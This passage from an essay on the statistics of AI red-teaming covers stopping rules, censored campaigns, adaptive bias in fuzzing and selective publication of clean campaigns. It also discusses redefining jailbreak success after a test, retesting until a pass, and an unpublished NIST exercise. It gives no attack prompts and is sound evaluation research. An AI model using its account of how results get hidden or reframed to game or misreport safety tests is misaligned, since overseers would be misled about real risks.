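The middle factor is no longer 1, because the stop was more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The stop is therefore part of the data, and the likelihood principle requires the reader to count it. Bayesians and frequentists agree on this, since both accept that the stopping rule principle covers only uninformative rules.

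Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, complains that statisticians seldom explain what it means for a rule not to depend on the unknown quantity. Suppose a report lists three attempts with one success. If p is the chance of success, the likelihood appears to be p(1 − p)², and the best estimate of p is 1/3. But suppose the tester also made a fourth attempt, having decided to report it only if it succeeded. Its absence means it failed, so the correct likelihood is p(1 − p)³ and the best estimate falls to 1/4. Lindsey contrasts this with a tester who stops if the third attempt fails and otherwise makes one more. That rule is harmless because it uses only results that appear in the report.

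### Four reasons to stop

A budget that runs out on a fixed date is the simplest case. The date arrives whether the system is weak or strong, so S is the same for every p and the stop adds no evidence about p beyond what is in the log. The choice of date can still be indirect evidence, because a developer who suspects a weakness might book two days of testing instead of two weeks. A reader who knows this should start with more suspicion. So for an unusually short test, such as the UK AI Security Institute's shortened test of Claude Fable 5, it matters who set the date and what they knew.

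In *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, the philosopher Katie Steele (2013) thinks that such cases explain much of the unease about optional stopping. The choice of rule can reveal what an experimenter believes or wants, and people then wrongly conclude that stopping rules always matter. Fletcher replies that this does not resolve the original dispute, which is about rules that reveal nothing of the kind. Steele's explanation seems right for many developers, whose choice of test may reflect private knowledge of the system.

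Hearing that a colleague has succeeded is directly informative. Suppose two testers attack the same system separately and at the same pace, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. One of them has failed 100 times when news arrives that the other has just succeeded on the hundredth attempt. The first tester stops and hands in a clean log. That log alone is about 2.5 times as probable at a success rate of 0.1% as at 1%. But the probability of the stop is p(1 − p)^99, which is about 4.1 times as high at 1% as at 0.1%. Together they give a likelihood of

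(1 − p)^100 × p(1 − p)^99 = p(1 − p)^199,

which is about 1.7 times as high at 1%. A reader who began at even odds would put the probability of the higher rate at 29% after reading the log and at 62% after learning why it ends.

If the colleague had needed more than about 255 attempts, the news would be evidence for the lower rate, because a success that late is more likely under the lower rate. The news shows that at least one attack works, however many attempts the colleague needed.

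Continuing can be informative for the same reason. If the first tester would certainly have heard of the colleague's success and stopped, then a log of 299 failed attempts implies that the colleague had also failed about 299 times. The evidence for a success rate of 0.1% over 1% then rises from a factor of 15 to more than 200. A reader can use the larger factor only if they know that the tester would have heard and stopped.

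A tester's running out of ideas can be evidence about p, depending on where the ideas came from. A tester who works through a list written beforehand will reach its end against any system, so the stop adds no evidence about p. But testers often get new ideas from replies that come close to what they want. A weak system gives more of these replies, so a tester is more likely to run out of ideas against a strong one. When ideas come from replies in this way and the log records only success or failure, the stop is modest evidence that the system resists this tester. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, because the tester may have had few ideas to begin with.

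The last case is a developer who ends the search because an attack seems close. Attacks seem close more often with weak systems, so the stop is evidence of danger, and a reader who sees only a clean log will be misled. Suppose the developer would be ten times as likely to stop at that point with a success rate of 1% as with a rate of 0.1%. A clean run of 299 attempts would then shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 15 for the log alone.

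Better records can make such a stop uninformative. If the log includes every partial success, and the developer decided based only on these, then S no longer depends on p given the log. The log now contains the evidence of danger, so a reader can weigh it. If the developer acted on something outside the log, such as a tester's remark that the next attempt would surely work, the reader needs to know that too.

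### Censoring

The same distinction appears in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long, and they call the observation censored. A red-team campaign that ends without a success is a censored observation of the time until the first success.

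If successes arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which corresponds to (1 − p)^n for n separate attempts. A censored campaign contributes e^(−λt) to the likelihood. A successful one contributes λe^(−λt), because it ran for t hours without a success and then produced one.

Suppose five testers attack a system separately. Three succeed, after 5, 10 and 15 hours, and two run out of money after 40 hours each. If λ is a constant hourly success rate, the likelihood is λ³e^(−110λ), and the best estimate of λ is three successes in 110 hours, or about one every 37 hours. Averaging only the successful testers' times gives 10 hours, because it leaves out the two who found nothing.

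This estimate is valid only if the censoring is uninformative, meaning that testers who stop at 40 hours would have had the same prospects as testers who continue. In a medical study, this condition fails if patients drop out because they are getting worse. In the red-team example, it fails if the developer sent the last two testers home just before they would have succeeded. Counting both as successes at 40 hours gives five successes in 110 hours, or one every 22 hours. If they had instead quit because they were stuck, 37 hours would underestimate the time they needed to succeed.

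Lindsey connects stopping rules to a closely related condition for missing data that the statistician Donald Rubin published in 1976. An analyst can ignore why data are missing if the reason depends only on data that were observed and reported.

### When the success rate changes during the search

The calculations so far assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Even when the reason for stopping is uninformative, this assumption can fail, because each attempt in an adaptive search builds on earlier ones and the chance can rise or fall.

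Later attempts may be more likely to succeed because the team learns. Suppose each of a team's first 300 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, while the team works out how a system refuses, and each later attempt has a 5% chance. There is a 74% chance that all 300 fail. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but the team would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 50 attempts.

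Later attempts may also be worse because the team has used up its ideas. Suppose a tester has 20 ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, and tries each one in 15 wordings that don't affect whether it works. The tester again makes 300 attempts and has a 36% chance of no successes. If that happens, the upper bound is 14% when counting ideas, compared with 1% when counting attempts. A second tester with 20 new ideas of the same quality would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

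The reason for stopping helps separate these cases. A team that ran out of money may have stopped when its attacks were at their best, so more time with the same people would be useful. A team that ran out of ideas probably stopped when its attacks were at their worst, so different people would be useful.

When there are some successes, their order can show whether the rate was constant. Lindsey imagines a statistician who watches a coin land heads on every fifth toss but records only the totals. The totals leave out the regular pattern, which makes it obvious that the tosses are not independent. But a clean run contains only failures, so their order offers no such check. A team that has found nothing needs other evidence of whether its search was becoming more or less likely to succeed.

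### What software testers do

Software engineers also have to decide when to stop looking for faults. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, began with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its design requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which it has to act. The company that owned the reactor could simulate realistic demands at random. If the company began by treating all failure rates as equally probable, it would need 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99% sure that the software met the requirement.

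If a failure occurred, the engineers would have to repair the fault. One proposal was then to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This sounds strict because it gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the bad news of the failure. Littlewood and Wright instead carry all the evidence forward. They compare two ways of stating the requirement, which give these totals for the demands needed, counting from the start of testing:

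| Failures so far | To be 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | To have a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first requirement, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must survive 5,635 more, which is stricter than the original test. But if it fails on the 4,602nd, the repaired version needs to survive only 2,033 more. Under the second requirement, the next test is always longer than the original, at 4,627 demands or more. This is because the expected failure rate after r failures in N demands is (r + 1)/(N + 2), so the first failure doubles the numerator and N must roughly double to bring the rate back down. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second requirement because it describes how the system will perform in use and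 always counts a failure against the software.

Their rules assume a constant failure rate. This is pessimistic if a repair succeeds, because they give no credit for it, but optimistic about a bad repair, which could make the software much worse. They acknowledge that their model does not allow for this.

The rules also depend on random sampling. In the reactor test, the engineers ran the demands in batches for convenience, such as all the pipe breaks together. Littlewood and Wright point out that they then had to finish every batch before applying the totals, because the demands completed before then were not a random sample. A red team that tests chemistry first and stops before reaching biology has the same problem.

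Fuzzing is closer to red-teaming. A fuzzer is a program that searches for faults in software by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. A blackbox fuzzer generates these inputs without feedback, while a greybox fuzzer keeps the ones that reached new parts of the code and varies them, so its search is adaptive.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies campaigns that have found no errors. The residual risk is the probability that the next input would reveal one. Nobody can estimate it directly from such a campaign, so the paper estimates the discovery probability, the probability that the next input reaches new code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains why this is an upper bound on the residual risk. The paper counts a bug as one of the things an input can reach, so an input that reveals a new bug always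 reaches something new.

A standard estimate of how much remains undiscovered comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The estimate divides the number of code elements reached exactly once by the number of inputs. An element reached only once would have been a new discovery if its input had come last, so many such elements suggest that more discoveries are near.

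Lee and Böhme give an example of how this can go wrong. After 99 inputs, four elements have been reached exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The next input enters a rarely visited part of the program and reaches about 1,000 new elements, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one element reached exactly once. There are three in 100, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs tested without feedback, this method reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous size.

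Risk is harder to estimate when the search is adaptive. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing greatly underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns, because the probability of finding a specific error rises as the fuzzer learns. They call this adaptive bias. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Böhme and colleagues proposed new estimators to correct the bias, but the problem remains difficult. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on greybox campaigns, one gave discovery probabilities that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Underestimates can lead to the release of unsafe software. The other two gave probabilities that were too high on average, which wastes testing time. The existing estimator was too high by a factor of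 roughly 70, and Lee and Böhme's own by roughly 30.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues also note, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the rate at which a fuzzer reaches new code keeps falling during a campaign. This is compatible with adaptive bias, because each remaining error can become easier to find even as the fuzzer exhausts the code within easy reach. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, warn that the bias may level off or grow again instead of fading steadily. They still describe when to stop as an open question.

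A red team could borrow the idea by recording new kinds of partial success. If 12 of its last 300 attempts each drew a kind of partly compliant reply that appeared in no other attempt, the corresponding estimate would be 4%, and the search would still be finding new kinds of reply. This is only an analogy, because testers would have to decide what makes a reply new, whereas code has definite parts to count. An attack might also succeed without any partial success before it, and human testers who learn from each reply would introduce adaptive bias.

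### Attacks nobody thought to try

These estimates cover attacks that the same search would find if it continued, including ones nobody has listed, but not attacks it would never produce. Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the problem of the catch-all hypothesis.

Ohkubo (2021), in *Revisiting the two predominant statistical problems*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. To calculate the probability that general relativity is true, a Bayesian needs the probability of the data if it is false. But "general relativity is false" covers every rival theory, including those no one has thought of, so nobody can say how probable the data would be. For a red team, the corresponding hypothesis is that some attack works, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

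One response is to average over the known rivals and treat the result as an approximation. Ohkubo cites the philosopher Branden Fitelson's objection that this approximation is unreliable, because a single rival that seems very improbable could change the average greatly. Another response is to define the alternatives within a statistical model, for example as all success rates between 0 and 1. The calculation then works, but the result is a degree of belief in a hypothesis only if the model contains the truth. Many Bayesians accept that none of their models is true, and Ohkubo argues that they then lose the interpretation that made their method attractive.

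Ohkubo regards this as the mirror image of the stopping-rule problem, with Bayesians troubled by one and frequentists by the other. In red-teaming, however, the catch-all is a problem for frequentists too. A severe test, in Mayo's sense, is one that would probably expose a claim as false if it were false, but a campaign cannot reveal a vulnerability to a kind of attack it never tries.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that no attack works on a system, a 30% chance that a known kind of attack works, and a 10% chance that only an unknown kind does. A campaign that would find a working attack of a known kind 90% of the time finds nothing. The three possibilities now have weights of 60, 3 and 10, so the probability that no attack works rises to 82%. Even a perfect search for known kinds of attack could raise it only to 60/70, or 86%, and would also raise the probability that only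 an unknown kind works from 10% to 14%.

The stopping rule cannot raise this ceiling, because it determines only how long the team searched among the attacks it could think of. The ceiling depends on the reader's initial 10%, and the best available guide to that number is how often new methods have broken systems that survived earlier tests. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that 60% was a generous initial probability that no attack works. To raise the ceiling, a developer needs testers who would try different kinds of attack, not more attempts of the same kinds.

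## Selective reporting of successful attacks

In most of the calculations about stopping rules, the reader had a complete log of the search. But a developer can also leave results out. Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they came out.

Suppose a developer hires one red team after another to attack the same unchanged system, and stops when a campaign finds nothing. The first four campaigns succeed and the fifth is clean. As in the earlier illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so each success multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, and each clean campaign divides them by nine. If the developer publishes all five results, the record is 729 (9³) times as probable if the system is unsafe as if it is acceptable, and a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule. If the developer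 publishes only the fifth, the reader sees one clean campaign, which at face value is nine times as probable if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe.

The developer stopped at the same point in both cases. But the reader of the shorter report cannot take its contents at face value, and has to consider how probable such a report was, given the developer's policy on what to publish.

### What a hand-picked result is worth

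Suppose the developer always runs five campaigns and shows a clean one if there is one. All five succeed against an unsafe system with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so the developer has a clean campaign to show in the other 41% of cases. With an acceptable system, it almost always has one. The likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.1^5) / (1 − 0.9^5) = 2.44,

which is 1.29 bits, compared with 3.17 bits for a single campaign that the developer would have published whatever it found. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of campaigns. The last column is for a reader who began at even odds.

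| Campaigns run, one clean one shown | Unsafe system produces a clean one | Acceptable system produces a clean one | Shift in the odds toward "acceptable" | Bits | Probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 times | 3.17 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 5.2 times | 2.38 | 16% |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 2.4 times | 1.29 | 29% |
| 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | 1.5 times | 0.62 | 39% |
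| 20 | 88% | over 99.9% | 1.1 times | 0.19 | 47% |

These figures are for independent campaigns. If later teams reuse the first team's ideas, each extra campaign adds less to the chance of getting a clean result, so the loss is smaller.

Frequentists and Bayesians agree that the publication policy matters here, just as both need the stopping rule when they learn only that a system passed. If the developer had instead published one of the five campaigns chosen at random, a clean result would again shift the odds by a factor of nine, even if the report itself were identical.

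Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give a general formula. Let r(x) be the chance that a result x reaches publication, and let R(θ) be the average chance of publication if hypothesis θ is true. Then

P(x | θ, published) = r(x) × P(x | θ) / R(θ).

When the reader compares two hypotheses, r(x) cancels, as the stopping factor S did, but R(θ) does not, because a policy that favors clean results leads to publication more often when the system is acceptable.

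Suppose a developer runs many campaigns against one system and publishes every clean campaign but only one in ten of the successful ones. R, the probability that a campaign is published, is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for an unsafe system and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 for an acceptable one. If a reader sees one published campaign and doesn't know how many others took place, a clean result shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of 9 × 0.19/0.91, or 1.9. A published success shifts them toward "unsafe" by a factor of 43, because almost all published campaigns against an acceptable system would be clean.

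The bias from selective publication depends only on how likely some results are to be published relative to others. A developer that published a random half of its campaigns would give readers less information but wouldn't bias it. Andrews and Kasy estimate that in experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results are over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. If developers favored clean campaigns as strongly, the factor of nine would fall to 1.3.

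They obtained this estimate by comparing original studies with systematic replications. Without selective publication, pairs with a large original effect and a small replication effect should be as common as the reverse, so any imbalance indicates selection. The same method could work for red-teaming if someone repeated a sample of published campaigns on unchanged systems. If 30 systems withstood the published campaign but not the repeat, and three did the opposite, campaigns that found no successful attack would be about ten times as likely to be published as campaigns that found one. The method requires publishing every repeat, whatever its result.

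### When the number of hidden campaigns is unknown

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this kind of selective reporting the "file drawer problem", because unwelcome results are left in a file drawer. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which the literature consists only of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance. The equivalent for red-teaming would be ten teams attacking an unsafe system, with only the team that failed through bad luck publishing its result.

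A reader who does not know how many campaigns took place can assign a probability to each possible number and use those probabilities to average the chance of the report. Suppose one, five and 20 campaigns are equally probable. For an unsafe system, the developer's chances of having a clean campaign to show are 10%, 41% and 88%, which average 46%. For an acceptable system, the average is 97%. The report therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 2.1. Averaging the strength of the evidence in bits across the three cases would give a factor of 2.9, which overstates the evidence.

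This calculation assumes that the number of campaigns does not depend on the system's safety, which is doubtful. A developer whose first campaign goes well may stop there, while one that keeps finding problems may keep commissioning tests. If developers ran one campaign on each acceptable system and 20 on each unsafe one, they would have a clean campaign to show for 90% of acceptable systems and 88% of unsafe ones, so a clean campaign would be almost no evidence of safety. If they ran 50 on each unsafe system, they would be slightly more likely to have a clean campaign for an unsafe system than for an acceptable one.

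A regulator can also work out how many campaigns the developer would have to have run for the decision to change. If the regulator needs the odds to shift by at least a factor of two, and the number of campaigns doesn't depend on safety, a clean campaign is enough if the developer ran at most six in total. With seven, the factor falls to 1.9. The regulator only has to judge whether seven or more campaigns are plausible, which is easier than estimating the number.

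### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that Bayesians often need not adjust for the fact that a result was selected as the best of several. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrates this with a laboratory that tests ten compounds and picks the one with the largest average effect. A frequentist adjusts for the selection, because the best of ten has probably been lucky. A Bayesian would reach the same conclusion about that compound if the laboratory had chosen it before the test.

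A Bayesian's prior already allows for luck. In Senn's example, the true effects vary around zero with variance 1, and each measurement adds an error with variance σ². The best estimate of a compound's true effect is its measured effect divided by 1 + σ², regardless of how many compounds were tested. With σ² = 4, the estimate is a fifth of the measurement. In a simulation, Senn chose 500 compounds at random and another 500 that each had the highest measurement in a group of ten. The true effect rose by 0.19 per unit of measured effect among the random compounds and by 0.20 among the selected ones, a difference due to chance.

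The same thing can happen with red-teaming. If 1,000 unsafe systems and 1,000 acceptable ones each undergo one campaign, about 100 unsafe and 900 acceptable systems survive. If the developers publish only these clean results, 10% of the published systems are unsafe, as the factor of nine implies. Selecting which systems readers hear about hasn't changed the odds that each one is unsafe.

Suppose testers now run five campaigns on each system and publish a clean one wherever there is one. The published reports cover about 410 unsafe systems and 1,000 acceptable ones, so about 29% of the systems covered are unsafe. Readers who still apply the factor of nine will badly underestimate that share.

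Whether a Bayesian must adjust for selective reporting depends on whether the hidden results concern the same system as the reported ones. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, gives the example of a laboratory that measures one treatment 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten groups, and presents the group with the highest average. A Bayesian must take that selection into account. Andrews and Kasy prove that selection leaves the posterior probabilities unchanged if each study concerns a separate quantity and the reader already knows how those quantities vary. They also prove that the reader needs a formula that corrects for selection if all the studies concern the same quantity.

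Even results from other systems can matter, because ignoring them requires a prior that they could not change. Senn compares having such a prior to having already seen thousands of treatments, so that nine more add almost nothing. Few readers know that much about a developer's systems, which may share training methods and safeguards, so results from one may be evidence about another.

Suppose half of all developers are careful, so that 10% of their systems are unsafe, and half are careless, so that 90% are unsafe. A developer has five systems red-teamed once each. A reader who sees one clean result and doesn't know about the other tests puts the probability that this system is unsafe at 10%. If the reader knows that the developer tested five systems and chose to show a clean one, the probability is 20%. If the reader also learns that the red teams broke the other four, the developer is almost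 certainly careless, and the probability rises to 49%.

A Bayesian who uses all the data needs no correction for selection, so if the developer publishes all the results and puts the clean one in the headline, the choice of headline doesn't affect the Bayesian's conclusion. But that conclusion still depends on the prior. In a comment that Mayo posted under Senn's article, Dawid warned that selecting a quantity after seeing the data can make this dependence "enormously inflated", and that a conventional prior may then give answers nobody should believe.

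### The published record and the full record

Researchers can measure selective reporting directly in medicine because a regulator holds the full record. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register the relevant trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify their methods in advance, and report the results those methods give. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about those trials.

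| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive instead | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94%, appeared positive. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

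A positive article was still some evidence, since the FDA agreed with 37 of the 48. The absence of an article was stronger evidence, since 22 of the 23 trials without one were negative or questionable, but doctors could use it only if they knew the trial had taken place. Similarly, if a red-teaming developer publishes its single campaign only when it is clean, silence shifts the odds toward an unsafe system by a factor of nine for anyone who knows that the campaign happened, but is not evidence for anyone else.

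The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment show that selection also occurs within a study. In each of these trials, the planned primary outcome was not statistically significant. Nine articles omitted it, two gave it less prominence, and all 11 highlighted a positive result. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether trials went unpublished because of decisions by the companies and researchers or by the journals.

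*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the published results exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. New requirements to register trials and report their results, which came into force in the meantime, may explain the improvement, though the comparison includes only 15 negative trials of the newer drugs. All five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, remained unpublished.

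An industry-wide average is a poor guide to any one product. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* calculates from the older data that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. Similarly, the average rate at which AI developers withhold campaigns would reveal little about a particular developer.

### How successes drop out of a report

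A developer can report selectively after only one campaign. If there is a 50% chance that someone finds a reason to leave out a red-team success, an unsafe system gets a clean report with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. A clean report then raises the odds that the system is acceptable by a factor of only 1.7. Even a 10% chance of leaving out a success reduces the factor from nine to 4.8.

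If the developer has already fixed the weakness that an attack exploited, it can reasonably leave the attack out of a list of current weaknesses. But the attack still shows how easily the team found a way in, and a reader who isn't told about it will think the search failed. A developer may also reclassify a success as minor, perhaps because the harmful reply was partly wrong. Such judgments are hard to avoid, but developers grade the severity of reports themselves, so they can make these judgments knowing the consequences.

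A developer may also rule a successful attack out of scope. If the developer set the scope beforehand, a reader who knows the scope can treat the null result as uninformative about the excluded harms. But a developer that narrows the scope after seeing the success hides a result that the search was supposed to be able to produce.

Scope and instructions affect the results even when nobody hides anything. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that a red team's rules of engagement prioritize certain risks, methods and tools, which influences what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of instructions in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had the same attacking program use each version against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions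 included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successes than descriptions in between.

A low success rate is therefore partly evidence about the instructions. A developer that tried several versions and published only the lowest rate would be reporting selectively, as would one that hid whole campaigns. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret results without the instructions that produced them. This is a fair warning about null results, but it goes too far for a reproducible success, which proves that a weakness exists whatever the instructions were. Among the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, some reports withheld the instructions to prevent misuse and others did not describe them at all.

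A developer can also change the definition of success after the test. Suppose the best attack in a campaign unblocks 70% of the harmful requests. If the developer then defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks at least three quarters of them, it can truthfully report that it found none. Three quarters is a reasonable threshold, and FAR.AI used it too, but two thirds would be just as reasonable and would give the opposite result. Suppose instead that the developer can choose afterwards among five criteria, and that an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each one. If the results were independent, the system would pass at least one criterion 41% of the time. Real criteria overlap, so the figure would be between 10% and 41%.

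Testers may change what counts as a success late in an exercise without intending to mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues report that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can help prepare for quantitative tests. People exploring a new system often need to see its replies before they know what to count as a success. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a null result is weak evidence because the exercise had no fixed standard for failure.

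### An unpublished government exercise

Sometimes a whole report goes unpublished. In October 2024, red-teamers attacked systems from four companies at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) is the organizers' account. The red-teamers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier exercise with 457 participants. They tried to produce violations in six risk categories from a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework, and also judged how useful the framework was. The paper describes the design and refers to an "undisclosed" government partner, but gives no count of successful attacks.

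The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes an August 2025 story in the magazine WIRED, which reported that the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and the targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the team wrote a report on the weaknesses it had exploited and that the report was never published.

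Several people told WIRED that officials had withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

What readers can infer from the report's absence depends on why officials withheld it. If they would have withheld it whatever the red team had found, for instance because of its subject, its absence was not evidence about the four systems. In that case the public lost a great deal of information, but the withholding did not bias the published record toward safety. If officials would have released a report that found no successful attacks, its absence was a sign that the attacks had worked. The accounts given to WIRED fit the first explanation better, though they come mostly from unnamed people.

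The figure of 139 shows that a reader who relied on the public record in early 2025 would have missed many successful attacks. It doesn't show how weak the systems were, because it combines four different products and several kinds of harm, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it without the number of attempts.

### The opposite bias

Outside researchers have the opposite incentive, because a new jailbreak brings them attention and sometimes money, while a week of failed attacks is seldom worth writing up. Readers may therefore learn little from a published jailbreak about how hard the weakness was to find.

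Suppose 200 outsiders each spend a day attacking a system, and only those who succeed publish. If each has a 20% chance against a weak system and a 1% chance against a strong one, the probability of at least one success is practically 100% for the weak system and 87% for the strong one. A report that someone has broken the system therefore shifts the odds toward "weak" by a factor of only about 1.15. The number of successes is much more informative, since readers should expect about 40 for the weak system and two for the strong one. But readers can rely on that number only if people keep publishing after the first jailbreak, when another one is no longer news.

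The two biases do not cancel out. Suppose the developer of the same system has also run 20 campaigns and publishes a clean one if there is one, and that its red teams succeed 90% of the time if the system is weak and 10% if it is strong. The chance of seeing both the developer's clean campaign and at least one outside jailbreak is 88% for the weak system and 87% for the strong one. Since readers are about equally likely to see both reports in either case, the pair would barely help them tell whether the system is weak or strong.

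Selective publication by outsiders would also undermine the comparison of original and repeated campaigns described above. Andrews and Kasy warn that their replication method may fail when researchers publish replications only if they "debunk" the original. If outsiders repeated the developers' clean campaigns and published only the successful attacks, every published repeat would contradict the original, even if contradictions were rare among all the repeats.

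### Withholding dangerous details

There is a strong case for keeping some successful attacks partly secret. A working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon is useful to an attacker as soon as it is public, and the developer may need weeks to block it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay otherwise critical of secrecy at AI companies, holds that nobody should release the details of successful attacks on sufficiently capable systems that are already in public use.

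The most dangerous successful attacks tend to be the ones with the best reason for secrecy, and also the ones that would most damage a claim of safety. If a red team finds 15 minor weaknesses and five severe ones, and the developer withholds everything about the severe ones, the public list contains only minor problems. Readers will conclude that the system is safer than it is, even though everyone involved may have acted responsibly.

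*On closed-door AI safety research* also collects evidence of other motives. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish about a problem without also offering a solution. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. But a current OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its research on extreme risks. According to the essay, which is explicitly speculative, ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most of the unpublished work.

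Developers can address much of the problem by publishing counts without methods. A statement that four of five campaigns succeeded, two of them severely, gives the reader the likelihood ratio of 729 instead of a misleading factor of nine in the other direction, without giving an attacker a prompt to copy. Counts can still help an attacker a little, because a high number in one field shows where to look. A developer could reduce this risk by combining fields or delaying the detailed figures until it has fixed the weaknesses.

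Another objection is that readers cannot check a bare count. They can't tell whether a success the developer graded as minor really was minor, or whether a campaign it excluded belonged in the total. Checking this requires someone outside the company to see the attacks. The United States already has a partial model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a public red-teaming competition. According to NIST, the center was to receive the competition's data, including the attack strategies participants submitted. A developer could similarly publish its counts and give the attacks behind them to such a body, which could check the grading without making the methods public.

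## Repairing and retesting until a test is passed

A developer whose system fails a red-team test can run the test again on the same system, repair the system and test it again, or test several versions and release the one that did best. Each of these can be reasonable, but it becomes undisclosed retesting when the developer reports only the later result. The missing results may be for the released system itself, an earlier version of it, or versions that nobody outside the company will ever use, so what a reader could have learned from them differs from case to case.

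### Waiting for a clean run

Suppose attacks succeed against a system 1% of the time, and a regulator asks for 299 failed attacks in a row. The developer does not change the system. It restarts the count after every successful attack and stops testing once 299 in a row have failed.

Each start has a 0.99^299, or 4.95%, chance of finishing without a success, so the developer needs 20.2 starts on average. Every start but the last ends in a success, which makes 19.2 successes on average. At one success per hundred attempts, the search takes about 1,900 attempts on average, and half of the time 1,400 are enough.

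If the developer publishes every result, a Bayesian is not misled, because a record of 19 successful attacks in 1,919 attempts is over 300 billion times as probable at an attack success rate of 1% as at 0.1%. A frequentist who knows that the developer planned to retest until the system passed gives the pass no weight, because even a system with a 1% rate was certain to pass eventually.

If the developer publishes only the last 299 attempts, both are misled, because the report looks just like the report of a planned test with no successes. Optional stopping turned into selective reporting when the developer treated each success as the end of one test and the next attempt as the start of another, and so discarded the first 1,600 or so attempts as parts of earlier tests.

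The betting test from earlier leads to the same conclusion. Someone who bets a new dollar on a success rate of zero after every loss finishes with $20.19 but has paid in $20.19 on average, so the final amount is weaker evidence than it looks.

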